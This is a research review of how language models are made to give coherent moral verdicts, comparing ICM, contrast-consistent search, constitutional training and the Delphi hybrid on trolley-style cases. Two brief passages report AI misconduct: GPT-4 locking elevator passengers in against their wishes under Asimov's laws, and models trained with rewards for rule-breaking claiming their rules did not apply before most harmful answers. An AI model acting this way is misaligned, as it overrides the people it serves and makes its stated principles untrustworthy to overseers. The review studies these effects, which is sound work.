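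KL(D‖P) = Σ D(π) log₂ [ D(π) / P(π) ]

The sum runs over all sets of answers π. If only one set can be true, the divergence is the length of that set's description, which in the trolley model is 1.94 bits for WWW and 2.32 for OOO. Qiu and colleagues conclude that developers should use a pretrained language model, because its very large training sample makes it the best available approximation to D.

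They acknowledge that this result concerns a worst-case lower bound, so another method might do better on typical cases, and that they haven't compared coherence with other penalties. The proof also requires known answers, which ICM doesn't use. They suggest that maximising coherence alone might work because the pretrained model has already absorbed the relevant answers from its training text, but they offer only a conjecture and an informal argument for this step.

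For mathematics, the assumption about D is reasonable, since there are true answers and much of what people write agrees with them. For morals, we first have to define D. If D is the process by which people reach moral judgments, a model trained on human writing may approximate it well, and the theorem is then about predicting what people would say. Alizadeh and colleagues measure accuracy in this sense, using crowd workers' labels as the standard. If D is supposed to generate correct verdicts, we must also assume that human writing tracks moral truth, and the theorem doesn't apply to any moral question that has no correct answer.

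A search may still return confident labels for such questions. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) mixed maths solutions with political value claims. They tested whether methods that train without correct labels on the target task were confident about the maths and unsure about the values, and none did this reliably. The researchers also gave models political statements to sort by factual accuracy, but most methods sorted them by political leaning because that feature was more salient to the model. Moral verdicts could likewise predict one another well because they follow something other than right and wrong.

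Qiu and colleagues discuss the objection that coherence might select a consistent but false set of beliefs. They reply that the complete set of true answers must have a shorter description than the average set drawn from the model, even if some of those answers aren't the model's likeliest. In the trolley model, the average is 2.31 bits. If all three acts are wrong, the condition holds, since WWW takes 1.94 bits. If all three are permissible, it narrowly fails, at 2.32 bits. It also fails if the lever and the trapdoor are permissible but pushing by hand is wrong, since that set takes 2.47 bits.

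They add that people have usually recognised false ideologies by their incoherence, and cite the defence of slavery, which conflicted with the idea of universal human rights. But people could also have resolved that conflict by denying that the rights were universal. A model trained mainly on the writings of a slaveholding society might assign that denial a higher probability, and coherence would then favour keeping slavery and restricting the rights.

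## What the search for mutually predictable verdicts has found in practice

On everyday moral questions, the search mostly produces the same verdicts as crowd workers. Alizadeh and colleagues ran ICM, the algorithm that looks for labels a base model can predict from one another, on Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 13B. They first used a random sample of 2,024 items from Norm Bank, a collection of about 1.7 million crowdsourced judgments. The models had to label claims such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice" true or false. With all four models, at least 81% of ICM's labels agreed with the crowd's. When the models judged each claim by itself, Llama 3.1 8B matched the crowd little more often than chance, and the 70B version did so about 75% of the time.

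ICM's labels also beat the chat versions of the same models, even when the chat versions had many correctly labelled examples in the prompt. They matched or beat models fine-tuned on the human labels, but Alizadeh and colleagues fine-tuned the chat versions and ran ICM on the base versions, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the model version.

The second dataset, ETHICS, has separate items for several moral frameworks. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

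| Framework | What the model has to judge | Each item by itself | With ICM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense morality | whether what someone did was clearly wrong | 65% | 86% |
| Deontology | whether an excuse exempts someone from a duty | about 58% | about 80% |
| Justice | whether a claim to deserve something is reasonable | about 58% | about 80% |
| Utilitarianism | which of two experiences is more pleasant | 52% | 60% |

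The other models show a similar gap. Mistral 7B rose from 67% to 96% on commonsense morality but only from 49% to 60% on the utilitarian items, and even Llama 3.1 70B rose only from 76% to 82% on the latter. The experiment can't show that coherence favours common sense over utilitarianism, because each framework had its own 1,024 items, which the search labelled separately, so no verdict of one theory competed with a verdict of another. The utilitarian items also require the model to compare scenarios rather than judge whether an act is right, so a model could get them wrong and still approve of pushing a man off a footbridge to save five others. In one item, the model compares an afternoon of hide-and-seek that made a little brother giggle with one that tired him out enough to nap without whining.

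The percentages also measure agreement with particular people. The ETHICS annotators were English speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain, and the dataset's creators threw out ambiguous items, in some cases requiring four of five annotators to agree. They took the longer commonsense cases from r/AmItheAsshole, the forum the tea case comes from, but kept only those with lopsided votes. This filtering removes many controversial topics, on which Moore and colleagues found models least consistent. Norm Bank's creators added logically paired statements, but a random sample of 2,024 out of 1.7 million would seldom contain both halves of a pair, so there were probably few outright contradictions for the search to resolve.

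A third test is closer to the problem of treating like cases alike. It combines 38 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 social groups, which gives 8,094 claims such as "women have the right to equal pay". A model that affirms a right for one group and denies it to another is inconsistent if the groups are equal in that respect. On average, the base models got 12.0% of the claims wrong, the chat versions 9.9% and ICM 4.1%. The improvement was smallest for religion, sexual orientation and gender identity.

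When a model granted a right to only some groups, the search tended to extend it to the others instead of withdrawing it from everyone. But a simple majority vote across groups would probably have done the same, since the base models already gave the expected answer to 88% of the claims. Some of the errors may not be moral errors, because "have the right" can describe what the law in some country grants. All the models made far fewer errors when the claims said "should have the right".

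### Different coherent outlooks from one model

A base model can also predict the views of people other than crowd workers. Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, used ICM to infer the views of particular groups. Each claim assigns a group one of the possible answers, which follows a phrase such as "The majority of Republicans would answer this question as". They ran the search separately for each group on the base version of Llama 3.1 70B, then put the labelled claims into the prompt of the chat version and tested it on new questions.

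About 90% of ICM's labels for each party, Democrats and Republicans, matched what most of its members had told pollsters. With ICM's labels, the chat model predicted the named group's answers to new questions about American politics 81.9% of the time, compared with 69.5% when it had only the group's name. On questions about 13 countries, its accuracy rose from 63.9% to 71.7%. Replacing ICM's labels with the correct survey answers made almost no difference (81.0% and 71.2%).

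So the same model and scoring rule can produce a Democratic set of answers or a Republican one, depending on a word in the prompt. Both sets are coherent, and neither scores higher until the prompt names a party. The labels are predictions about other people, so a model that predicts Republican answers isn't endorsing them. But a question like "Is it permissible to pull the lever?" leaves open whose standards apply, and a base model can draw on many sets of standards. If the prompt doesn't name a group, something else must determine which set the search arrives at.

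Mahbub and colleagues also tested whether coherence itself helps or whether coherent labels help only because they tend to be correct. They randomly changed ICM's labels until the set was less coherent but its accuracy was still within half a percentage point of the original. The chat model did worse with these scrambled labels on all four datasets, and across models they did worse in 23 of 24 combinations of model and dataset. Mahbub and colleagues report a difference of roughly eight points on both opinion surveys, but their own breakdown for the 13 countries gives 71.7% with ICM's labels and 67.0% with the scrambled ones, a difference of 4.7 points. They also describe the scrambled labels as no better than none on that survey, but the model reached only 63.9% without examples, about three points lower than with the scrambled labels.

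The likely reason is that ICM's mistakes follow a pattern. If the search portrays Republicans as slightly more conservative than they are, the chat model can still infer from the wrong labels that it is dealing with conservatives, which it couldn't do from random mistakes. This helps when the pattern is roughly right, but a wrong pattern should spread to new questions more reliably than scattered errors would.

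The method didn't help every group. Accuracy didn't improve significantly for Nigeria, Russia or American Independents, and it fell for Brazil. Independents may have no single set of opinions for the search to find. Mahbub and colleagues suspect that the training text contains too little from people in the three countries. A weak base model is another obstacle. With OLMo 3 7B, the smallest model they tried, ICM's examples made predictions worse on three of the four datasets.

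For the three countries with the lowest accuracy, they added a little human input. After a first search, they found the question whose label the other labels predicted least well, set that label to the group's real answer, and searched again with it fixed. They did this once in each of four rounds of testing, so each country needed only four answers. The table compares the resulting accuracy with that of two other ways of choosing questions.

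| Country | Least predictable label | Least confident prediction by the chat model | Random question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 70% | 37% | 42% |
| Britain | 76% | 72% | 61% |
| Indonesia | 61% | 54% | 54% |

Mahbub and colleagues report a gain of more than thirty points for Nigeria from a roughly even start, which is hard to reconcile with a final figure of 70%. The advantage over the other two ways of choosing is still clear, at least for Nigeria. After the human answers were added, the labels became less coherent but more accurate for all three countries. In these cases, the set that the model found most coherent was further from what people in the country think than a less coherent one. This would be expected if the search recovers the outlook that the training text attributes to a group, whether or not the group holds it.

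### Consistency fits any feature

The problem of telling one consistent pattern from another is older than ICM. In 2022, Burns and colleagues introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which looks for a model's knowledge in its activations. For each question, such as whether cats are mammals, the method takes one text that ends in "yes" and another that ends in "no". It then trains a probe, a simple formula that turns the activations for each text into a probability that the answer is true. CCS makes this quantity small:

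L = [ p(yes) − (1 − p(no)) ]² + [ min( p(yes), p(no) ) ]²

The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second requires one of them to be close to zero, so that the probe can't satisfy the first by outputting 0.5 for every statement. Burns and colleagues hoped that few features of a text other than its truth would meet both conditions.

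Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that every yes-or-no feature of the questions has a probe for which L is zero. If a feature h is 1 for some questions and 0 for the others, the probe can give p(yes) = h and p(no) = 1 − h. The two always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so L is zero. For moral questions, h could be whether the act is wrong or whether the story takes place indoors. The proof shows only that such probes exist. Which one the training finds depends on the model, the prompt and the training procedure, and the formula does not favour the one that tracks truth.

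Experiments show that training can easily settle on a distinction other than the intended one. Farquhar and colleagues gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, film reviews to classify as positive or negative. They added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, or chance. Two simpler methods, which look for the largest differences between activations, sorted the prompts by the added word instead. CCS did so perfectly in many runs but not in others, although the runs differed only in their random starting values.

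In a more realistic version, the prompt said that a character, Alice, thought the review was positive or negative, again chosen at random. The methods then predicted Alice's opinion regardless of the review. In another version, Alice always gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism, and nearly half of the CCS probes learned to give her answers on that topic.

Farquhar and colleagues expected later methods with stricter consistency requirements to avoid distractions as crude as "Banana", but still to be distracted by the opinions of people like Alice. A model trained to predict internet text needs to represent what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and each set of beliefs can be as consistent as the truth. Two and a half years later, Mahbub and colleagues found separate Democratic and Republican label sets, which fit this description.

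### How salience sets the direction

Alizadeh and colleagues see ICM as an answer to this objection because it also requires the labels to predict one another. This requirement rules out features the model can't recognise but leaves all those it can. Which of these the labels end up following depends largely on salience, meaning how readily the model sorts examples by a feature without being told which one to use.

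In an invented example, a model has to label political statements, and it gives odds of 4 to 1 that the label "true" marks left-wing statements rather than accurate ones. In either case, it expects one label in ten to be a mistake. The first statement is left-wing but inaccurate. The model gives "true" a probability of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, so the search labels it "true". The model then treats that label as evidence. The label is nine times as likely if labels follow political leaning than if they follow accuracy, so the odds rise to 36 to 1. A second statement of the same kind raises them to 324 to 1. The model is now almost certain that "true" marks left-wing statements, although its only evidence is its own guesses.

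Once every statement has a label, mutual predictability is practically the same whether the labels follow accuracy or political leaning, because in either case the other labels make the pattern obvious and each label easy to predict. The coherence score that Qiu and colleagues use would still favour political leaning, but only by 2 bits (log₂ 4), however large the collection. Salience has most of its effect early on, when there are few labels, and chance can also matter then. ICM starts with about eight random labels, and if these happen to support accuracy just once more than political leaning, the odds become 9 to 4 in favour of accuracy.

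Wen and colleagues built a task to show what happens when the intended feature isn't salient to the model. They imagined someone who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and had ICM judge which of two poems was better, where exactly one contained the word "sun". The rule is simple and perfectly consistent, but ICM did no better than guessing, because Llama 3 70B doesn't associate the quality of a poem with the sun. The search would probably also miss an unusual moral principle, even if its verdicts were all consistent with each other.

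### Sorting by politics instead of truth

The political example resembles an experiment in which Canavan and colleagues asked for factual accuracy and mostly got political leaning. They used Llama 3.1 8B and statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact. Accuracy and political leaning were uncorrelated in the data, so a method couldn't do well on accuracy by following politics. Every method followed the prompt when it asked for political leaning, but only those that combined many probes into one did so when it asked for factual accuracy.

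The study used bootstrapped prompting instead of ICM. Bootstrapped prompting needs less compute and reuses each round's labels as examples in the next. It was among the methods whose results tracked politics rather than accuracy.

A second dataset consisted of comments on news sites, some toxic and some sexually explicit. The task was to identify the sexually explicit comments, but most methods produced labels that matched toxicity at least as well as they matched sexual explicitness. Bootstrapped prompting was the exception on this dataset, so a distracting feature doesn't always determine the labels.

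In a third test, the models had to choose the correct one of two solutions to a maths problem, and Canavan and colleagues added a distracting cue to one solution at random. The size of the effect depended on the cue:

- When the prompt mentioned that a professor had given the same answer as one of the solutions, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points.
- Extra exclamation marks and other punctuation in one solution changed it by less than 5 points.
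- Putting one solution into the past or future tense changed it by less than 2.

Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion did the most damage because it is the most salient of the three. Moral cases often include remarks about what other people think, as in the Reddit posts whose narrators report that their friends took the other side.

The test closest to moral judgment mixed maths solutions with political value claims. One claim was that the law should treat the right to bear arms as fundamental to personal liberty. To compare a method's confidence on the two, Canavan and colleagues calculated how much of the total spread in its scores came from the maths solutions. A method that is equally confident about both gets 50%, and one that stays neutral on all the value claims gets close to 100%. No method without correct labels for the task reached 60%. A probe trained with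 labels that marked the value claims as neither true nor false did much better, so the model's activations did contain the information needed to tell the two apart.

In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, a summary of the same study, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) add that bootstrapped prompting ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct. The method both sorted the value claims by politics and labeled the liberal side "true". Marking all the conservative answers correct would have been just as consistent. Since the prompt did not mention politics, both the sorting and the labeling must have come from the model, Llama 3.1 70B, and from the other examples in the prompt. A base model trained on different text might sort the same claims differently or label the other side "true".

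A programmer who had reimplemented ICM informally tested how the search divides moral dilemmas when nobody specifies which feature matters. He or she ran it on a collection of everyday dilemmas and asked the model every hundred steps to explain its labels. By about the middle of the run, the explanation had settled on two groups. One contained acts of restraint, self-care and keeping to one's principles, and the other contained assertive acts that follow from duty or take a risk for a moral purpose. This was a single run, described in a forum comment, and a model's explanation of its labels may not match what produced them.

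If the explanation is accurate, the result is philosophically odd, because keeping to principles and doing one's duty both belong to deontology but ended up on opposite sides. The division looks more like a difference of temperament than of moral theory, and it doesn't separate right from wrong, since both descriptions are flattering. The same person also ran the method on a set of common misconceptions and got a similar mixture. One group of labels went to claims that were true, nuanced or carefully qualified, and the other to claims that were false or exaggerated, so a cautious tone may have counted as evidence of truth.

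### Whether mutual predictability does the work

If salience matters so much, a simpler method might find the same patterns without scoring mutual predictability. The success of bootstrapping with enforced consistency suggests this, as does another comparison by Shrivastava and colleagues. They put examples with random labels, half true and half false, into the prompt, and this alone closed 53% to 93% of the gap between an unaided model and one given many correctly labelled examples. Random labels can't teach a model which answers are right, but they can show it the kind of question and the form of the answer, which seems to be enough to bring out much of the model's existing knowledge.

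The consistency rule can also reveal information about the correct labels. For one of the original datasets, a collection of questions that invite common misconceptions, the rule was that two answers to a question must get the same label if both are in fact true or both are false. Writing this rule requires knowing the correct labels. If one answer to a question is obviously false, the rule also determines the labels of the harder ones. Shrivastava and colleagues point out that this can inflate the accuracy of any method that uses the rule. A rule about which moral cases are alike would have a similar effect. In the trolley example, requiring the same verdict for the lever, the trapdoor and the push settles most of the moral question before the search begins.

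The benefits also seem limited to what the model can already do. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training set from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, fine-tuning on correct labels improved accuracy by roughly 10 points. The methods without correct labels mostly didn't improve, and some fell almost to chance. Shrivastava and colleagues didn't test ICM at that size.

Fabien Roger, a co-author of both the ICM study and this follow-up, was at first enthusiastic about mutual predictability because he had found that a version of it for probes worked nearly as well as training on correct labels. After the follow-up experiments, he wrote that he had become more sceptical that mutual predictability explained ICM's success. The probe version did about as well as CCS, the older method whose objective any yes-or-no feature can satisfy.

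This need not contradict the finding by Mahbub and colleagues that coherent labels work better than scrambled ones of equal accuracy. They tested whether a coherent set of examples is useful once someone has it, while Shrivastava and colleagues tested whether getting good labels requires an explicit search for coherence. Bootstrapping may produce coherent sets without such a search.

No one has yet compared ICM with bootstrapping on moral verdicts. Alizadeh and colleagues compared it with unaided models and with models that had human labels. The two methods could agree on most of the Norm Bank items and still differ on sets of cases like the three trolley verdicts, where a confident label on one act can conflict with the best-fitting combination of all three.

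## When a general principle conflicts with a verdict on a case

The methods so far compare verdicts with other verdicts. If a principle comes in at all, the developer writes it as a fixed rule about which cases must match. Other methods state principles in ordinary language and leave the model to apply them. The best known is Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, describe its first phase as follows:

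1. A model trained to be as helpful as possible answers a set of potentially harmful requests.
2. A copy of the model criticises each answer in the light of one principle, drawn at random from a written list called the constitution.
3. The first model revises its answer to meet the criticism.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat several times, with a new principle each time.
5. The developers train a new model on the revisions, together with answers to ordinary requests.

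In the second phase, the new model writes pairs of answers, a judge model picks the answer in each pair that better fits a randomly drawn principle, and reinforcement learning makes answers like the ones picked more likely.

When a model is trained on a constitution, it writes its own training answers, as in consistency training, but the standard for them comes from outside the model. If a draft answer conflicts with a principle in the constitution, only the draft can change. Suppose the draft approves of pulling the lever in the trolley problem but condemns pushing someone off the bridge. A constitution that requires saving as many lives as possible changes the verdict on the push, while one that forbids killing an innocent person changes the verdict on the lever.

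A third principle, that nobody may use a person's body as a means of rescue, would permit the lever and forbid the trapdoor and the push. The invented model never produces this pattern, OWW. Voting can't select it, and both joint scores rank it last, because these methods rely on the model's existing probabilities. Putting a principle in the prompt changes those probabilities before the model answers, so revision could produce verdicts that the model would never have given without the principle.

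Drawing principles at random can preserve a contradiction. If three of the four relevant principles favour saving the most lives and the fourth forbids killing, revisions that each follow the principle drawn will approve of the push three quarters of the time and condemn it the rest. A model trained on them would learn to give both verdicts. He, Nadeem and colleagues point out that real constitutions contain such conflicts, for instance between being as helpful as possible to the user and following various safety rules.

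*Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) describes a newer method, which trains a model to revise its answers using whatever constitution it is given instead of one particular set of principles. The model drafts, criticises and revises within a single response, and each training prompt comes with a constitution drawn at random from a large pool. A model that had learned this perfectly would approve of the push under one constitution and condemn the lever under another.

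### When the reading of the principle moves

A model's interpretation of a principle can change even when the wording doesn't. He, Nadeem and colleagues had GPT-4 operate an elevator under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure a human or to let one come to harm through inaction. After a passenger told GPT-4 that the city was locked down because of a deadly virus, a couple who seemed unaware of this asked for the lobby, and GPT-4 locked them in to keep them safe. Later, told that some time had passed, it let them out under the same law because holding them longer risked doing more harm than good.

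To measure how much interpretations of a rule differ, researchers had five open models judge whether responses in 1,000 real conversations complied with each of 56 rules adapted from a constitution for Anthropic's Claude. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For a rule about recognising universal equality and fair treatment, at least one model disagreed in more than 85%.

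These figures look worse than they are because one differing answer is enough to break the consensus. If each of the five models independently gave the less common answer 13% of the time, they would fail to agree in about half of the conversations. But such a small rate of dissent can't explain the 85% figure, which points to real disagreement about what the equality rule requires.

The researchers told five models to read each rule narrowly, then broadly, and looked at the conversations where this reversed the judgment. Without instructions, all five sided with the broad reading more often, although most preferred the narrow one for a rule about avoiding toxicity, racism and other harms. A broad reading of "do not kill" might forbid diverting a trolley towards someone. A narrow reading might forbid only a direct attack, so a model could still judge diverting the trolley acceptable without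 giving up the principle.

*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) reports that when two models agreed that a principle applied, they favoured different responses 27.8% of the time. A single model run twice disagreed with itself 19.5% of the time, so most of the disagreement between models could be instability rather than a settled difference in interpretation.

More detailed principles help, but they don't resolve every disagreement. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro use a detailed constitution to label conversations as harmful or harmless, and 191 disagreements remained. In a sample checked by hand, most were ambiguous, and each model cited a different provision of the constitution. One might cite a rule against slurs and another the exemption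 for educational material. A human adjudicator could settle these cases only by deciding how suspicious to be of the user, which the constitution didn't specify.

These studies compare different models or repeated runs, so they don't show how critique and revision would change one model's reading during training. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, found evidence of such a change under a different kind of training. When later training rewarded models for breaking a rule they had been taught, the models argued that their rules didn't apply before 92% of their harmful answers, compared with 34% for a model never taught the rules. A model can therefore keep referring to a principle in its reasoning even as the principle has less influence on its verdicts.

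One remedy is to attach decided cases to each principle. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that telling a model to be "just" doesn't settle what the word means, and recommends adding human decisions on varied cases to illustrate it. These decisions would limit how the model could interpret the principle, so the principle would no longer automatically override a verdict on a case.

Anthropic's 2026 constitution leaves more to the model's judgment. As quoted in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), it warns that rules can lead to poor outcomes "when followed rigidly" and says that judgment makes it possible to weigh competing considerations in new situations. But when a model uses its judgment to decide whether a rule should yield, its starting dispositions have more influence on the result.

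### Letting either side give way

In *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, Brophy (2025) compares current AI constitutions to that of the United States, which the Supreme Court can reinterpret without amending. He would let developers revise the principles as well as reinterpret them. He suggests treating rules as heavily weighted constraints that can be changed when they conflict with firm judgments about cases or with well-supported theories from other fields.

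He, Nadeem and colleagues tried a version of this in which the principle changes. They prompted one judge model with twelve strategies for reading a rule, and another program rewrote the rule to reduce disagreement among the resulting judgments. This made the judgments more consistent, but a rule that plainly permits every killing would produce as much agreement as one that plainly forbids every killing. Their general formula limits such rewriting by penalizing undesirable rules, such as those that depart too far from the original text, and the developer chooses how much weight the penalty gets.

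*Self-CTRL* (2026) proposes scoring a model's explanation of its behaviour by how well an outside judge can use it to predict that behaviour. Suppose a model says that only the number of deaths matters but condemns the push in the trolley problem. Its explanation would score higher if the model changed either the principle or the verdict, so the score alone doesn't favour one change over the other. An explanation can also score well without being a good moral principle. *Self-CTRL* gives the example of a model that refuses requests if and only if they contain the word "bomb". Similarly, "I condemn any act described as pushing" could predict a model's trolley verdicts well.

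### How the Delphi hybrid weighs rules and cases

*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes the most explicit method for weighing a principle against a verdict. Delphi is a language model trained to predict the crowdsourced judgments in Norm Bank. A second system, the Delphi hybrid, combines Delphi's predictions with rules based on ten moral principles from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill".

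Given an event like "shooting a bear to save your child", the hybrid gathers judgments from several places. Delphi judges the whole event, some paraphrases written by GPT-3, and the separate parts, here "shooting a bear" and "save your child". The rules supply further judgments. Each judgment is positive, neutral or negative, and the system marks the pairs that contradict each other. A solver then decides which judgments to keep by making this sum as large as possible:

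Σ wᵢxᵢ + Σ xᵢⱼ

Here xᵢ is 1 if the solver keeps judgment i and 0 if it drops it, and wᵢ is the judgment's weight. The second sum runs over the contradictory pairs, and xᵢⱼ is 1 unless the solver keeps both judgments in the pair. Delphi's verdicts on the whole event and its paraphrases have weight 3. The rules and Delphi's verdicts on the parts have weight 1. The final answer is the majority vote of the judgments the solver keeps.

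Suppose Delphi approved of the push and several rules condemned it, with each rule contradicting the verdict:

| Rules against the verdict | Score if all stay | Score if the verdict goes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 + 2 = 5 | 2 + 2 = 4 | The verdict stays |
| 3 | 3 + 3 = 6 | 3 + 3 = 6 | Tie |
| 4 | 3 + 4 = 7 | 4 + 4 = 8 | The verdict goes |

With four rules, dropping the verdict loses its 3 points but removes four contradictions. Dropping a judgment improves the score when the number of remaining judgments it contradicts is greater than its weight.

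A judgment's weight therefore makes it harder to remove but doesn't help it remove others. Doubling the weight of the four rules wouldn't help them remove the verdict, since each contradiction still counts for one point. Raising the verdict's weight to 5 would keep it in, with a score of 9 against 8. But the description of the final vote doesn't mention weights, so four surviving rules could still outvote it.

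The formula also leaves some conflicts undecided, because dropping a rule that contradicts only the verdict loses one point and gains one. With two such rules, the solver gets 5 points whether it keeps both, one or neither. The final vote would be "wrong" if it keeps both, a tie if it keeps one and "permissible" if it keeps neither, so the result depends on how the software breaks ties.

Paraphrases can reverse the outcome. If Delphi approves of the push in three wordings, each of the four rules contradicts three verdicts. Dropping the rules then gives 9 + 12 = 21 points, compared with 4 + 12 = 16 for dropping the verdicts. It would take more than nine rules to outweigh three consistent approvals. In this system, training a model to give the same answer across wordings would therefore make its case verdicts harder for principles to overturn, even if it had reached those verdicts for a poor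 reason.

Jiang and colleagues show how the rules can correct an error. Delphi classed "mass genocide for greater good" as neutral but two paraphrases of it as negative. Six rule-based judgments were also negative, as was the hybrid's final answer. If the neutral verdict contradicted all six, dropping it would have lost 3 points and gained at least 6.

The hybrid improved accuracy, measured as agreement with human annotators, by 3.7% on difficult questions collected from Delphi's public website, but lowered it by 2.0% on a sample from Norm Bank. The principles could overrule Delphi on a particular event. However, the researchers chose the weights that worked best on development data, so the principles received about as much influence as helped the system match people's verdicts on cases.

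Applying the rules also requires interpretation. Another language model infers an event's likely causes and consequences, and the system counts morally relevant terms in those inferences. Under one rule, a killing is likely to be neutral if protecting life features more strongly than killing in the inferences. A change in these inferences could therefore reverse a rule's verdict even if the rule stays the same.

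The solver drops a judgment only for the event it is evaluating, and neither Delphi nor the rules change as a result. In a separate experiment, Jiang and colleagues retrained Delphi with corrected answers to about 78,000 questions from the public website, many of them about race and gender. Its error rate on the test that combines human rights with social groups fell from 1.3% to 0.7%. They brought the idea of equal treatment into this training through their choice of cases, without a written rule.

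*Are You the A-hole?* (2026) uses a similar solver on conflicting comments about moral disputes. It treats each comment as testimony and weights it by a credibility score for its reasoning, so a few highly rated comments can outweigh many others. The people who define good reasoning therefore have a large influence on the verdict.

### How a broad value can absorb narrower ones

A model might also come to favour a broad principle without a designer giving it one. *Value systematization* (Ngo, 2023) describes how an agent can come to treat its earlier values as special cases of simpler, broader ones. Ngo's clearest human example is utilitarianism. Its adherents begin with much the same moral intuitions as other people and end up caring mainly about maximising welfare, which accounts for many of those intuitions and overrides others.

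Ngo sees two opposing pressures in this process. Simplicity favours a few broad values, while conservatism, in his sense, favours keeping existing values and goals. Someone who mainly wants simplicity may accept the push for the sake of a rule about saving lives. A more conservative person will keep both trolley verdicts and put up with a longer principle that distinguishes them. (Formal models of reflective equilibrium give such pressures numerical weights.)

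In the discussion below his essay, Ngo names two conditions under which he expects agents to systematise their values. The first is that they value simplicity, which he thinks most do strongly. The second is that they have an incomplete picture of the world and want well-defined preferences over a wide range of situations. He illustrates the second with people who accept all three claims of the inconsistent triad. He argues that until they systematise, they have no procedure for deciding what to do when their rules conflict.

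Several commenters disagreed. One asked why an agent that cares about three things for their own sake would replace them with a fourth that generates them. The commenter suggested that the agent could use the broader value as a shortcut for quick decisions and keep checking it against the originals. Ngo replied that the originals are often too vague to preserve unchanged. Before Darwin, people had a rough idea that organisms suit their environments, and the theory of evolution changed that idea instead of just summarising it. The commenter answered that a preference for simplicity would have to be stronger than all the values it overrides, and that the simplest set of values is an empty one.

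Another objection is that people can settle conflicts by adding exceptions. As chess players become experts, their rules become more detailed and gain more exceptions, and moral skill may develop similarly. Someone could follow the rule against killing in the push case and the rule about saving lives in the lever case, without looking for one rule that covers both. A third commenter asked why people wouldn't just follow whichever intuition feels stronger at the time, as they often do.

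The broader value also may not actually replace the older ones. One commenter suspected that many self-described utilitarians have a verbal commitment to utilitarianism that competes with older values they still hold. The equivalent for a language model would be learning to state a principle while still judging cases as before.

Ngo also describes the opposite process, value concretization, in which a broad value becomes narrower. If a system that has learned to acquire resources then trains only in settings where money is the only resource, it may end up valuing only money. The two processes can also work together. Once a broad value has absorbed most of the others, a remaining value that doesn't fit adds a lot of complexity for what it contributes, and training may remove it. A model might lose its objection to pushing people this way once its other verdicts depend on the number of lives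 saved.

Ngo calls the account speculative. He suggests that gradual training makes networks conservative, because it changes their values slowly, while their known bias towards simple solutions has the opposite effect. He doesn't offer a measure of either pressure, and he notes that what counts as simple depends on the concepts an agent already has. So the account doesn't predict whether a given model would give up its verdict on the push or on the lever. Ngo also thinks AI systems may systematise their values much less than people do.

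### Which verdicts people revise

People's first verdicts on moral cases are often inconsistent, partly because the order or wording of the cases influences them. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Schwitzgebel and Cushman reported that order influences professional philosophers' verdicts as well as other people's. In 2015 they reported that philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection.

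In *Transfer Effects Between Moral Dilemmas*, Wiegmann and Waldmann (2014) use the causal models that people form of the cases to explain how judging one dilemma affects the verdict on another. Horne, Powell and Hummel reported in *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision* (2015) that a single case can also change a more general belief.

Researchers have paid less attention to what people do about an inconsistency when they can reconsider. *Fallible but improvable*, a 2026 conference study, examined this with 1,313 participants in its main experiment. Participants rated five pairs of cases on a six-point scale and later rated them again. The researchers considered the two cases in each pair morally equivalent. One group saw the cases separately both times. A second group saw each pair side by side in the second round. People in a third group also saw their own earlier ratings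 and had to say whether those ratings were consistent.

In the first round, participants gave different ratings to 62% of the pairs. The first two rows of the table show what happened to those pairs in the second round, and the last row covers all five pairs.

| | Separately again | Side by side | Side by side, with earlier ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference became smaller | 56% | 68% | 66% |
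| Difference disappeared | 38% | 52% | 51% |
| Average fall in total inconsistency | 23% | 38% | 48% |

The researchers picked the pairs in the first two rows for being inconsistent, so some would have become more consistent by chance. The last row avoids this problem by also including pairs that were consistent at first. Total inconsistency fell even in the group that saw the cases separately, so reconsidering seems to help by itself.

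Seeing the cases together helped more, and the difference was statistically significant. Showing participants their earlier ratings had no clear further effect. The total fell by 48% instead of 38%, but this difference wasn't significant, and people resolved practically the same share of inconsistencies. Noticing an inconsistency was neither necessary nor sufficient for reducing it. Across all groups, 30% of the inconsistent pairs stayed exactly as inconsistent, and 7% became more so.

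The published results don't show which rating in a pair moved. Most of the inconsistencies were fairly mild. In the first round, the ratings in an inconsistent pair differed by an average of about 1.7 points out of a possible 5. Moving from "somewhat wrong" to "wrong" is easier than reversing a verdict, so people may give up one side of a flat contradiction less often.

If language models have picked up these habits from human writing, their verdict on one trolley case may depend on whether they have just judged another, and the weaker verdict may shift towards the firmer one. Himmelreich's tests suggest that GPT-4o's verdict against pushing someone is the firmer of the two. Training that compared the two cases might therefore leave that verdict unchanged and make the model less likely to approve of pulling the lever.

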